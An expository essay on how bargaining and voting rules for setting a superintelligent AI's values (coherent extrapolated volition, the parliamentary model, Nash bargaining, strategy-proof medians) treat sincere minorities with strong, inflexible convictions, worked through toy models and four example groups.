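# Rules against stubbornness in AI value bargaining and their effect on sincerely intense minorities

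## Bargaining over an AI's values, and why stubborn demands are a problem

An AI powerful enough to shape a whole society's future would need a goal, and the people who have to live with the result disagree about what that goal should be. Some proposals would use bargaining to choose it. The AI works out what each person values, treats the people as parties to a negotiation, and acts on the deal they would reach. But parties who refuse to compromise tend to do well in negotiations, so a designer has reason to add an anti-stubbornness rule, which is any feature of a bargaining or voting procedure meant to stop extreme or inflexible demands from gaining extra influence.

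But some people who refuse to compromise are sincere. To an outsider, a devout community may look exactly like a hard bargainer, and so may someone with deontological convictions, who holds that certain acts are forbidden whatever good they might do. Do the rules burden these people as well as bluffers? If so, does the burden wrong them, and could they prove their sincerity by giving something up?

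### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal behind much of this debate is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Fred's volition, Yudkowsky's term for what he wants in the sense that matters, is box B. Extrapolated volition extends this idea to what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Under CEV, a superintelligent AI would work this out for all living humans and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky restated the plan in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. In his example, the AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips,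 because nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

In the 2004 essay, agreement depended on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Wishes counted for more when people backed them with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy", which comes close to describing a religious minority. Blocking an outcome was also supposed to take less agreement than bringing one about. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules, reducing them to guesses about what a pleasant future would contain, so they are better evidence of what he hoped for than of how CEV would work.

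Extrapolation alone would remove some stubbornness. In another of the essay's cases, Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really out of hatred. Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that later Fred would be horrified by the killing, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. No one knows how much real conviction would survive extrapolation. A man who keeps a day of rest because of a factual mistake might give it up, while a neighbor who keeps it out of loyalty to a way of life might become more committed to it.

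Recent work on alignment treats CEV more as a precursor than as a plan. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV makes humanity's hypothetical wants the test of correctness throughout, which requires solving the entire extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing must extrapolate to one coherent endpoint. If flourishing does not, more disagreement remains after extrapolation, and the method for settling it matters more.

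### A parliament of delegates

To handle the remaining disagreement, Yudkowsky adapted an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates make deals and then vote. Yudkowsky's version replaces the theories with extrapolated people.

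Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the original model with a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she likes them in that order. Of her 100 imaginary delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also count pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Before any bargaining, only 30 delegates regard the curry as permissible, compared with 50 for the clams. Newberry and Ord still expect the curry to win, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams, but none strongly oppose the curry.

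Those ten have bargaining power because of an odd voting rule. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates do not know that. Because they believe ten delegates have a 10% chance of getting their way, everyone else has a reason to find something the ten can accept. If they expected plain majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49.

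Newberry and Ord also argue that the model resists fanaticism, because a theory's seats depend only on its likelihood and it cannot increase its overall influence by treating every decision as momentous. This argument is fair for delegates who spend a fixed budget of votes, but it does not cover a delegate whose favorite outcome terrifies everyone else.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The disagreement point of a bargain is the outcome each party would get without a deal, and it strongly affects what the parties agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) write in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

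The standard way to turn this into a prediction or a recommendation is the Nash solution, the bargain that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose two towns must divide 100 hours of machine time, and each hour is worth the same to either. If both get nothing without a deal, the product is largest at 50 hours each. If the first town would have 40 hours without a deal and the second none, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the first town's share, and it is largest when x is 70. The first town keeps its 40 hours and gets half of the remaining 60.

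Between real parties, the disagreement point depends on power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses that it reflects what each side can do to the other, and that nothing in the theory ties it to what anyone had before they met. In an imaginary parliament no such fact exists, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list some candidates: the worst available result for every party at once, a fixed default such as doing nothing, or the "random dictator", where a draw weighted by each party's share picks one party to get its favorite option. Some participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's idea, thought the random dictator was the natural choice. The delegates' imagined lottery is also equivalent to it if they make no deals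 and all vote for their own favorites.

Under the Nash solution, a stubborn demand can win a party a larger share. Suppose the two towns again have nothing to fall back on, and the first declares that anything under 80 hours is useless to it. Every split that gives it less than 80 then counts as a gain of zero for that town, which makes the product zero. The Nash solution therefore gives it 80 hours, where a flexible town would have got 50. Lotteries reduce this advantage. If the towns may draw lots, the product is highest with a 62.5% chance of the 80–20 split, with the second town otherwise taking all 100 hours, and each town averages 50 hours. This helps when the dispute is over machine time, but less when the parties consider drawing lots over the matter an offense in itself.

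With or without lotteries, the only inputs are the preferences each party reports, so a town that really cannot use 79 hours gets the same result as one that is bluffing.

### One percent and Hell

Every party so far has wanted something for itself, but Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) adds a party that wants something done to others. In its thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. Each delegate represents its person perfectly, so nothing goes wrong with the extrapolation. The fanatics are also assumed to be sincere, meaning that they want heretics punished because they think heretics deserve it, not as a threat to get something else.

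The fanatics' delegates believe that even a few votes for maximum punishment carry some chance of bringing it about. They will cast those votes unless offered something better, and would happily trade a small chance of the maximum for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates also believe that a few votes carry some chance of success, so they agree to vote for the lesser punishment in order to remove the maximum. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided a clever AI could think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and then torments those minds for 10<sup>15</sup> years.

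Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, with credit to Cederborg, and reduced it to arithmetic. Let 1% of people want, as a real preference and not a tactic, to make Hell for everybody but themselves. Score an empty future as 0, Heaven as +1 and Hell as −100, and suppose the other 99% would all choose Heaven. For them the random-dictator baseline is worth

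0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01,

or about zero. They would do as well with nothing at all, so they would concede almost everything to be rid of that one chance in a hundred. Yudkowsky concludes that the harm-seekers could "steal the entire future", and that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Hell is only ten times as bad as Heaven is good, the baseline is worth 0.89 and the majority would give up about a tenth of what it hoped for. If Hell is a thousand times as bad, the baseline falls to −9.01 and the majority would accept a future much worse than an empty one, which is the situation Cederborg describes. This calculation gives only the worst deal the majority would accept. How much better the actual deal is depends on the rest of the procedure and on whether the fanatics would settle for something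 else, such as a few galaxies of their own. If they value only punishment, they will not, and any deal they prefer to the baseline must include some punishment or some chance of it.

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, though he admitted he could not fully specify what that meant. A ban would not stop Cederborg's fanatics, because voting for what they want is not blackmail. Nor can a designer simply drop the imagined lottery, because then, as Cederborg points out, any majority that held together, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg's own repair would ignore hostile wishes about a person unless that person approved of counting them, and there are other possible repairs.

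### Two small groups, one page

Yudkowsky put his 2023 note directly below a passage where he argues for letting small groups win. He writes that a vegan should not need to seize control of the procedure to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence can supply whatever else they want, he argues, so even a small part of the population that strongly opposes it should be enough to stop it.

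Vegans ought to prevail and the harm-seekers must not, though both are small groups with strong, sincere feelings. They differ, at least on the page's own assumptions, in where their leverage comes from. Vegans win because giving in to them burdens everyone else very little, while the harm-seekers win because refusing them leaves everyone else much worse off. A rule that simply discounts strong demands would weaken both groups.

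That distinction is also less clear than it looks, because vegans are easy to accommodate only if the rest of humanity really does not mind, and people who prize hunting or animal sacrifice would mind. Nor does Yudkowsky offer a guarantee to intense minorities in general. Further down the page, he considers a world where 90% of people would get so much out of owning artificial slaves that they outbid even a strong minority objection in the parliament.

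### Four properties that people run together

Talk of "extreme" or "fanatical" preferences mixes up several things, and a rule against one of them may miss the others entirely.

Intensity is how much a person cares about one matter compared with the others at stake. Inflexibility is unwillingness to accept partial satisfaction or to trade one matter for another. A parent may care intensely about a child's school and still accept the second-best one, while someone who mildly dislikes gambling may refuse every compromise about it. Extremity is how far a position lies from what most other people want. Wishing harm on others is different from all three because it concerns what the preference is about.

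Cederborg's fanatics show why the difference between intense and inflexible preferences matters. Their preference is intense, extreme and cruel, but they are eager to compromise, and the compromise itself is horrific. A rule that punished only refusal to bargain would miss them and instead penalize someone who refused to give up a day of rest.

Intensity can also be sincere, feigned or adopted. Sincere intensity is a real conviction that the person did not form to gain influence, and a sincerely intense minority is a small group of people who have it. Feigned intensity is reporting a stronger or less flexible preference than one has, like the town that could in fact use 79 hours. Adopted intensity is really coming to hold a stronger or less flexible preference because holding it brings influence. For example, a movement might learn that the bargain favors the unbending and raise its children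 to be unbending. The children would not be lying, and an AI that could read their minds perfectly would find a real conviction. Better lie detection therefore addresses feigning but not adoption, unless the procedure also examines where a conviction came from.

### Four groups to test the rules on

Four groups show that these properties can occur separately. The first is a community that wants one day a week without AI services in its own town. The second is the vegans of Yudkowsky's page. The third believes that no AI may imitate a dead person for anyone, including mourners outside the group who want to hear a parent's voice again. The fourth is Cederborg's group, who want heretics punished. All four groups are small, and their members are sincere unless otherwise stated.

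| Group | Inflexible? | Far from what most people want? | Whom the demand binds | Wishes harm on others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly day without AI | Probably; a few hours off is not a day of rest | No | Its own town | No |
| Vegans | Some are; others would accept less harm to animals as progress | Somewhat | Everyone who uses animals | No |
| No AI imitation of the dead | Yes | Probably | Everyone | No, though mourners may lose something they want |
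| Punishers of heretics | No | Yes | Everyone else | Yes |

The entries are stipulated, and real communities would be less clear-cut. Residents of the first town who do not share its faith might want their AI services on the day of rest, and then the demand would bind outsiders after all.

### What it means to penalize the sincere

A rule penalizes a sincerely intense minority if a sincere member ends up worse off than they would have under the same procedure without the rule. For example, a limit on how far any one group can move the result penalizes the first community if it leaves them with an afternoon when the bargain would otherwise have given them their full day. The comparison is not with life before the AI or with an ideally fair division.

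The rule's effect on a sincere community also depends on how everyone else behaves. Without the rule, a dozen other towns might invent sacred days, and the real one might get lost among them. A rule that deters false claims could then leave the sincere town better off, even if it also limits what that town can demand. So a rule that looks harsh on strong demands may or may not penalize the people who make them sincerely, and finding out takes a model or some evidence about who would pretend.

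A rule can penalize people without wronging them. Any rule that stops people from punishing heretics penalizes those who sincerely want to, but few would say it wrongs them. The vegans are a harder case. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky holds that if a minority wants animals protected and the majority does not, it is reasonable for the minority to use some of its negotiating strength on the matter. Someone who regards killing animals as close to murder might answer that nobody should have to give up negotiating strength to prevent it.

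## Bargaining models: how each defense treats a sincere and a feigned refusal to compromise

It is hard to see whom a rule against stubbornness hurts in a real dispute, because nobody knows for certain who is bluffing. A modeler can decide which parties are sincere in refusing to compromise, then compare what each party gets.

### A pie and two kinds of refusal

A and B have to divide a pie, and neither gets any of it unless they agree. A values every slice equally. B claims that any share below 60% is worthless to B, and that each extra slice above 60% adds the same value. If so, a share s is worth (s − 0.6)/0.4 to B, or zero if s is below 0.6. B is either sincere or a pretender who values every slice equally, as A does.

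Suppose first that the only possible deals are plain divisions of the pie. The Nash solution maximizes

(1 − s) × (s − 0.6)/0.4,

which is largest at s = 0.8, halfway between B's claimed minimum and the whole pie. B gets 80% in either case. To a sincere B that share is worth 0.5. To a pretender it is worth 0.8, and honesty would have brought only 0.5. Bigger claims pay better still: a claimed minimum of 90% would bring in 95%.

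A designer might respond by refusing to give anyone more than half. The pretender then gets 50%, the same as by being honest. A sincere B also gets 50%, but that share is worth nothing to them, so half the pie is wasted. A gentler rule would accept claimed minimums of up to half. Both kinds of B would then claim exactly half and get 75%, so the pretender would still do better than by being honest, and the sincere B's share would be worth 0.375 instead of 0.5.

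If the parties can use lotteries, the Nash solution is a fair coin flip for the whole pie. The flip is worth 0.5 to A and 0.5 to a sincere B, so the product is 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the 80–20 division. No agreement has a higher product, because the two values never add up to more than 1, and under that limit the product is largest when both are 0.5. The sincere B is as well off as with 80% of the pie. A pretender who makes the same claim gets the same coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to them, no more than they would have got by being honest.

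| Possible deals | Worth to A | Worth to a sincere B | Worth to a pretender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain divisions | 0.2 | 0.5 (80% of the pie) | 0.8 (80% of the pie) |
| Plain divisions, nobody gets more than half | 0.5 | 0 (50% of the pie) | 0.5 (50% of the pie) |
| Divisions and lotteries | 0.5 | 0.5 (coin flip for the pie) | 0.5 (coin flip for the pie) |

Each column uses that person's true values, with 0 for no pie and 1 for all of it.

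### Where the coin flip fails

The sincere B breaks even only if B does not mind risk. Suppose instead that the first slices above 60% matter more to B than later ones, so that B's satisfaction is the square root of the earlier figure. Plain division would give B about 73% of the pie, worth 0.58. The Nash solution with lotteries is still the coin flip, worth 0.5, so allowing lotteries leaves this B slightly worse off.

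Even with lotteries, a party can also gain from other lies. If B has no minimum but values any share at its square root, the Nash solution gives an honest B only a third of the pie. By claiming to value every slice equally, B can get half. One participant in *CEV-inspired models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that no method can both exhaust every mutual gain and leave nobody with a reason to lie. He adds that lying gains nothing under a random dictator. But a random dictator can miss a good compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a case where each of two parties scores its own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a third option at 0.7. A coin flip between the favorites is worth 0.5 to each, while the Nash solution picks the third option and gives both 0.7.

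A value of 0.5 is also only an average. If A and B flipped a coin for each of a hundred pies, they would get about fifty each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a similar defense of lotteries, that if many people each draw lots, society ends up with something close to a split. But an AI that settles the future once draws only once, and the loser gets nothing.

The most serious problem is people who will not gamble over the matter at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people accept such gambles even in ordinary charity. In their example, a donor named James cannot decide whether to fight poverty or animal suffering and wants to divide his budget. If the benefits increase in proportion to the spending, the Nash solution treats dividing the budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it as equally good, but they do not expect people who want to divide their money to be just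 as happy with the coin. Their version of bargaining theory assumes that every party values a lottery at its expected value, and they write that they do not know how to do without this assumption.

A community that regards drawing lots over its holy day as sacrilege does not value lotteries that way. In the pie example, if B reports that a chance at the pie is worthless, only plain divisions have any value to B, and the Nash solution again gives B 80%. A pretender can report the same thing, so the lottery protects A from false claims about the value of slices but not about the value of lotteries.

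### Trading one matter for another

If the parties have several matters to settle, trading can achieve much of what the lottery does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories and has two decisions to make. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two others die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory mildly favors killing the one person, but cares much more that the money goes to reducing extinction risk. The other mildly favors helping the homeless, but cares much more that Jenny does not kill.

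If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin flip for each. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. On a scale where each theory's best combination scores 10 and its worst −10, her joint choice scores 9 for both theories, while two coin flips would average 0 for each.

The same kind of trade could protect the day of rest. Suppose a devout community and the rest of its town have to decide whether to have a weekly day without AI services and where to run a power line. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about them. The community puts 90 on the day and 10 on the power line, and the rest of the town does the reverse. Flipping a coin for each issue would give each side 50 points on average. If the community gets its day and the rest of the town chooses the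 route, each side gets 90 points, and a sacred matter isn't left to chance.

Trading also leaves a community worse off if it fakes this particular claim. Suppose the community cares about the power line as much as its neighbors do and only pretends to be devout. It gets the day, which is worth 10 points to it, but loses the route. Honest bargaining would have given it 50 points.

The sincere community could benefit from a different lie, however. It could pretend to care about the power line almost as much as its neighbors do, putting 89 points on it and only 11 on the day. The Nash solution would then give it the day plus about a 44% chance of choosing the route. By its real values, the community would get 94 points instead of 90, while the rest of the town would drop from 90 to 51. The community would gain by hiding how much the day matters to it and being compensated for giving up something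 it barely wants.

All of this works only if a community has something it can give up. It can be inflexible about one issue and still trade well, but if it holds every issue under negotiation sacred, it has nothing to offer.

### Caring more about one thing, or about everything

Suppose B announces that everything matters to them a thousand times as much as it does to A. The product of the two gains becomes a thousand times larger for every possible deal, so claiming to care more about everything doesn't change the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a possible advantage, because nobody has to find a common scale for the values of different parties.

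It does respond to something close to intensity, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe as considering a choice more important than a typical one. In the town's negotiation, the community won its day because it put 90 of its 100 points on that day. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would not have won it anything more.

This sensitivity disappears if a negotiation covers a single choice between two options. Each party prefers one option, and the strength of that preference is only a matter of scale. If the disagreement point is as bad for each party as losing, the Nash solution is a coin flip weighted by the size of the parties. Whether intensity counts therefore depends on how many matters the designer puts into one negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because any choice short of bargaining over everything at once seems arbitrary. If an AI settled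 the day of rest and the power line in separate negotiations, the community would face a coin flip over each and could not trade one for the other.

### A different outcome if talks fail

Other proposed defenses change what goes into the bargain. Each responds to a different feature of a preference: its sincerity, its content, or its form (such as a steep rise or a sharp cut-off). The limit of half a pie responded only to form.

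Yudkowsky's 2023 note on the Arbital page rejects the random dictator as a disagreement point (the outcome if there is no deal) but does not name a replacement. The choice can greatly change a minority's chance of getting its way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a condition under which a tiny party gets exactly what it wants from a version of the Nash solution that weights parties by size. Applied to people, the condition covers a 1% minority that wants something that would leave the majority one unit worse off. If having no deal would leave the majority 100 units worse off than conceding, and the minority no worse off than losing the argument, the minority gets its way with certainty. If having no deal would leave the majority only one unit worse off than conceding, the minority's chance falls to 2%.

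One possible defense is for the AI to do nothing if there is no deal. The punishers of heretics would lose their leverage, because an idle AI punishes nobody. The community that wants a weekly day without AI and the group opposed to AI imitations of the dead would be in a strong position, since both get what they want if the AI stays idle. The vegans would be in a weak position, because the slaughterhouses would keep running. This defense does depend on the content of a group's demands, but haphazardly, because it favors whichever groups the present state of the world happens to suit. It doesn't help in the pie example, where no deal already means no pie for anyone.

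A stricter version would permit only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without a deal, which in effect gives a veto to whoever is least willing to compromise. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that this rule permits nothing, since in a large population any choice by a powerful AI, including inaction, would make someone worse off. One person who thinks an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, together with one heretic who objects to punishment, would be enough to rule out every outcome.

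### One scale for everyone

An AI could also skip the bargaining, put everyone's values on a common scale and add them up. The opening proposal in *CEV-inspired models* assigns each person a 1 for the best the AI could do for them and a 0 for the worst. This crudely caps influence, because nobody can add or subtract more than 1. Claiming to need 60% of the pie also no longer helps B. The total is 1 if either person gets the whole pie and less for any split, so B gets at best a coin flip for the whole pie.

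But a commenter points out that people can now gain by pretending to be easy to satisfy, which flattens the ends of their scale. If B claims to be perfectly content with 90% of the pie, every slice up to that point counts for slightly more when B gets it than when A does, so B gets 90%.

Strong aversions also reduce people's influence over ordinary matters. Another commenter imagines Alice, who likes cookies, and Bob, who likes cookies and hates whippings. Suppose there is one cookie to give away and a whipping is nine times as bad for Bob as the cookie is good. The cookie then takes up a tenth of Bob's scale and all of Alice's, so Alice gets it, even if nobody meant to whip anyone. The devout community may be in Bob's position. If its members can imagine an AI desecrating everything they hold holy, their weekly day takes up only a small part of their scale. The same goes for vegans who think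 about the worst an AI could do to animals.

One suggested repair is to set the scale only after dropping any outcome that could be made better for somebody without making anyone else worse off. This removes the outcomes in which Bob is whipped, unless somebody wants him whipped. If the population includes people who want heretics punished, the worst torments would stay on the scale and shrink the weight of everyone else's ordinary wishes. The punishers would gain little, because each of them counts for at most 1 and nearly all of every heretic's scale counts against what they want.

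Other ways of setting the scale are much worse. Cederborg considers an AI that gives everyone's values the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. In his example, Bob sees one exact future as perfect and all others as equally worthless. Over a huge number of options, such values hardly vary, so the AI must scale them up enormously to match everyone else's. If there are 10<sup>21</sup> options and other people's values spread evenly from worst to best, Bob outweighs eight billion people, even if all of them rank his choice last. The danger comes from anyone who would accept only one exact future, or claims they would. None of the four groups is that narrow, since countless futures contain a weekly day of rest.

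Each version of this defense depends on form, and a sincere report gets the same treatment as an identical false one.

### Rules about what people may want

Cederborg's own repair, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, filters wishes by their content, regardless of how sincere they are. The AI counts a wish about a particular person only if the wish expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics' delegates can then no longer vote for torturing heretics, so the heretics don't need to make concessions to prevent it.

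The other groups are harder to classify. Members of the devout community presumably approve of each other's wishes about their shared day. A resident who wants AI services that day probably does not, so a wish to cut that resident off would be excluded. The group opposed to imitations of the dead would lose much of its case, because its demand concerns mourners who would not consent to it. The vegans' position depends on how their wish is described. A wish that animals not suffer is not about any human being, but a wish that hunters stop hunting is about the hunters, who would object.

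All these groups could also try to get their demands admitted by claiming concern for the people affected. A day of rest might be good for the reluctant resident, and a mourner who talks to an imitation might never recover. A fanatic might believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg says almost any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat of maximum punishment. That seems right, but in milder cases someone still has to decide which kinds of unwanted concern count.

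The Arbital page has a different filter, which Yudkowsky designed for the case where most of extrapolated humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of the people who contributed to building it. The second can approve or reject the first but not edit it. If it rejects the first, the AI starts again with all living humans, but discards every extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither work out what other people want nor care about their welfare. If the contributors' CEV rejects this fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

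Yudkowsky wants the filter to have a kind of poetic justice, in that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally have no good complaint when others unilaterally leave them out. The filter also applies to parts of a person's reasoning, so someone could keep a say in most matters but lose it where they would trample on others.

The punishers would presumably lose most of their influence, unless they too could claim to care about the souls of the people they hurt. The vegans would keep theirs, and so would the devout community, however inflexible, since refusing to work on a holy day does not imply a willingness to rule the next town without asking its residents. The opponents of imitation are a borderline case because they might care a great deal about people in mourning and still ban the imitations without consulting the mourners.

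The procedure includes one measure against strategic behavior. If an extrapolated person worries about the contributors' check, the AI deletes the worry and continues as if they had never had it. This stops people from adjusting their wishes to pass the check, but it does not remove a bluff about anything else. Neither the fallback nor Cederborg's rule helps in the pie case, because B's demand for 60% is not aimed at anyone, and a person who cares about everybody's welfare can still bluff about how much pie they want.

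### Refusing to pay for threats

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives the example of a person who owns a device that can do $1,000 worth of harm to someone else, at no cost or benefit to the owner. In one established method of dividing gains, each side chooses a fallback in case talks fail, and the two sides split the benefit of avoiding those fallbacks equally. The owner's best fallback is to threaten to use the device, which gains the owner $500.

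Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each side does what it would really prefer if talks failed, given what the other side is doing. The owner has no reason to use the device for its own sake, so the threat now gains them nothing. But there are usually many such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea beyond two parties.

Sincerity does matter under this proposal, but it also helps people who would sincerely carry out a harmful threat. Suppose the owner gets one dollar's worth of pleasure from using the device. If bargaining fails, the owner really would use it, ending up $1 better off and leaving the victim $1,000 worse off. Avoiding that outcome saves $999 in total, and after an equal split the owner ends up with $500.50, so one dollar's worth of pleasure is enough to restore the whole threat. The same applies to the punishers of heretics,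 whose pleasure in punishing is worth far more than a dollar to them.

The devout community and the vegans lose little from the change, since their refusals are not threats. But the theory gives no way to tell whether a person who refuses is unable to compromise or unwilling to. Diffractor uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent gets out of the way. If the car has a wheel, the opponent starts demanding that the driver swerve some of the time. A believer who says "I cannot work today" is claiming to have no wheel, but an opponent may answer that the believer has one and will not turn it.

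In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes a different approach, which lets people disagree about fairness without profiting from it. Under his rule, you accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal you consider fair. In his example game, each player gets 12 for full cooperation and 8 if they cannot agree. Suppose the other player honestly thinks the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for them. Accepting that would give everyone a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. Yudkowsky would instead accept 10 for you and 11 for them, which leaves both players above 8 but the other player below the 12 they would have received by agreeing to 12 each. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

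In the pie example, if A thinks half is fair, A could accept B's demand for 80% with a probability of 62% and otherwise walk away. A pretender would then average just under half the pie and would have done better by being honest. But a sincere B, for whom 80% of the pie is worth 0.5, would average only 0.31, and A would average 0.12. The coin flip would have given each of them 0.5. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discuss a variant in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. A would get 20%, B would get 50%, and the remaining 30% would be wasted. A sincere B would again have a share they cannot use.

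Yudkowsky's rule penalizes people more the further their demands depart from other people's idea of fairness, whether or not they are sincere. A town that wants its own quiet day might face a small penalty, because few outsiders would mind. The group that wants to stop every mourner on Earth from hearing an imitation of a parent's voice would face a large one. The punishers would gain nothing from their demand, provided the heretics could tolerate the outcome if talks failed.

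### Where a conviction came from

Diffractor's fallback rewards people for really wanting to do what they would otherwise only threaten to do. A commenter on the post concludes that this gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts. In the example, the device's owner could earn $500 through adopted intensity, by learning to enjoy using the device.

*CEV-inspired models* includes a proposal for separating sincere values from those adopted for advantage. After a commenter complains that people could reshape their values to suit the AI's method, others discuss discounting values according to what caused them. One question is how far back the AI should look, for example whether a child should benefit if the parents genetically altered the child's values before birth. The reply, roughly, is that the AI should look back as far as it needs to find out how much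 people's values depend on the expectation that holding them would be beneficial. Another suggestion is to work out what would have happened if everyone had believed the AI would use a method that does not reward lying, such as the random dictator, and then use a different method.

This defense comes closest of all these to testing sincerity itself. It would remove both B's pretense and the device owner's acquired taste if the AI could determine what people would have wanted had their wants brought them no influence. A community that has kept a weekly holy day for centuries should pass easily, and so should most vegans. The fanatics should pass too, because they hate heretics for reasons unrelated to the AI. The test therefore leaves their influence intact, and some other rule has to deal with them.

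The opponents of AI imitations of the dead are harder to assess. Their conviction is recent because nobody needed a view before the technology existed. They formed it in response to AI, though perhaps not in response to an AI's way of counting values, and the two could be hard to tell apart if people learned of both in the same decade. A simple cut-off date that counted only convictions held before the method was announced would penalize this group along with the opportunists.

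Motives are also mixed. A congregation might become stricter partly because its members find strictness meaningful and partly because a leader has noticed that strict groups do well. The test would have to discount part of a conviction that members experience as a whole. Children raised in the stricter congregation would then lose influence, even though their belief is sincere, because of a calculation someone else made before they were born.

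## Voting theorems: what manipulation-proof rules do to strong minority views

An AI would have to examine people's thoughts or their past to find out where a conviction came from. A voting rule uses only what people report, so it must treat a devout resident and someone pretending to be devout the same way if their reports are identical.

A designer can still remove the reason to pretend by choosing a strategy-proof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Theorists have worked out what these rules look like in many settings, and in most of those settings how strongly anyone feels doesn't affect the outcome.

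### The mean and the median

Suppose five residents have to choose how many days a year their town will go without AI services. They report 40, 45, 50, 55 and 100. The mean is 58, and the median, the middle report, is 50. If the fifth resident reports 60 instead of 100, the mean falls to 50 and the median stays at 50.

Under the mean, a resident who really wants 60 days therefore gains by claiming to want 100, and claiming 110 would make the mean exactly 60. A resident who sincerely wants 100 has the same incentive, and could get all 100 days by reporting 310. Dietrich and List (2026) describe the general pattern in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*: anyone who finds the average too low can raise it by overstating their view, and anyone who finds it too high can do the reverse. If all five residents exaggerate as much as they can, four report 0 and the one who wants 100 reports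 365, so the reports show only which side each person is on. The mean is then 73.

Under the median rule, a resident who wants more than 50 days gains nothing by asking for even more, because the median stays at 50. Asking for fewer than 50 could only lower the result. The same holds in reverse for residents who want fewer than 50 days, and the resident who wants 50 already gets it.

The argument relies on preferences being single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favorite number and likes results less the further they are from it. Some inflexible people don't have such preferences. A believer might want 100 days but consider a half-kept observance worse than none, and so prefer 45 days to 50. That believer could get 45 by reporting 0 instead of 100.

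This protection leaves the sincere resident worse off. They get 50 days under the median, compared with 58 under the mean if everyone reports honestly and 73 if everyone exaggerates. Dietrich and List point out that the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. On a yes-or-no question, the median amounts to majority rule. A small group of vegans would lose such a vote even if most people hardly cared about eating meat. The punishers of heretics would also lose, without anyone having to judge what they want.

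### How much choice a designer has

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that few voting rules are strategy-proof when the options lie on a line. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) restates his theorem for single-peaked preferences. If a strategy-proof rule treats all voters alike and never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, it must be a generalized median. The designer of such a rule adds fixed values to the voters' reports, one fewer than there are voters, and takes the median of them all.

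With five residents there are four fixed values. If the designer sets two at 0 and two at 365, the result is the ordinary median of the residents' reports. If all four are at 365, the middle of the nine values is the highest report, and the town gets 100 days without AI. This rule is also strategy-proof, and it strongly favors a minority that wants more days. But it gives 100 days to a resident with a faint preference for them just as it does to a devout one, and a minority that wants fewer days gets nothing. The designer can choose in advance which side of a question to favor, but can't make the rule favor the residents who care most.

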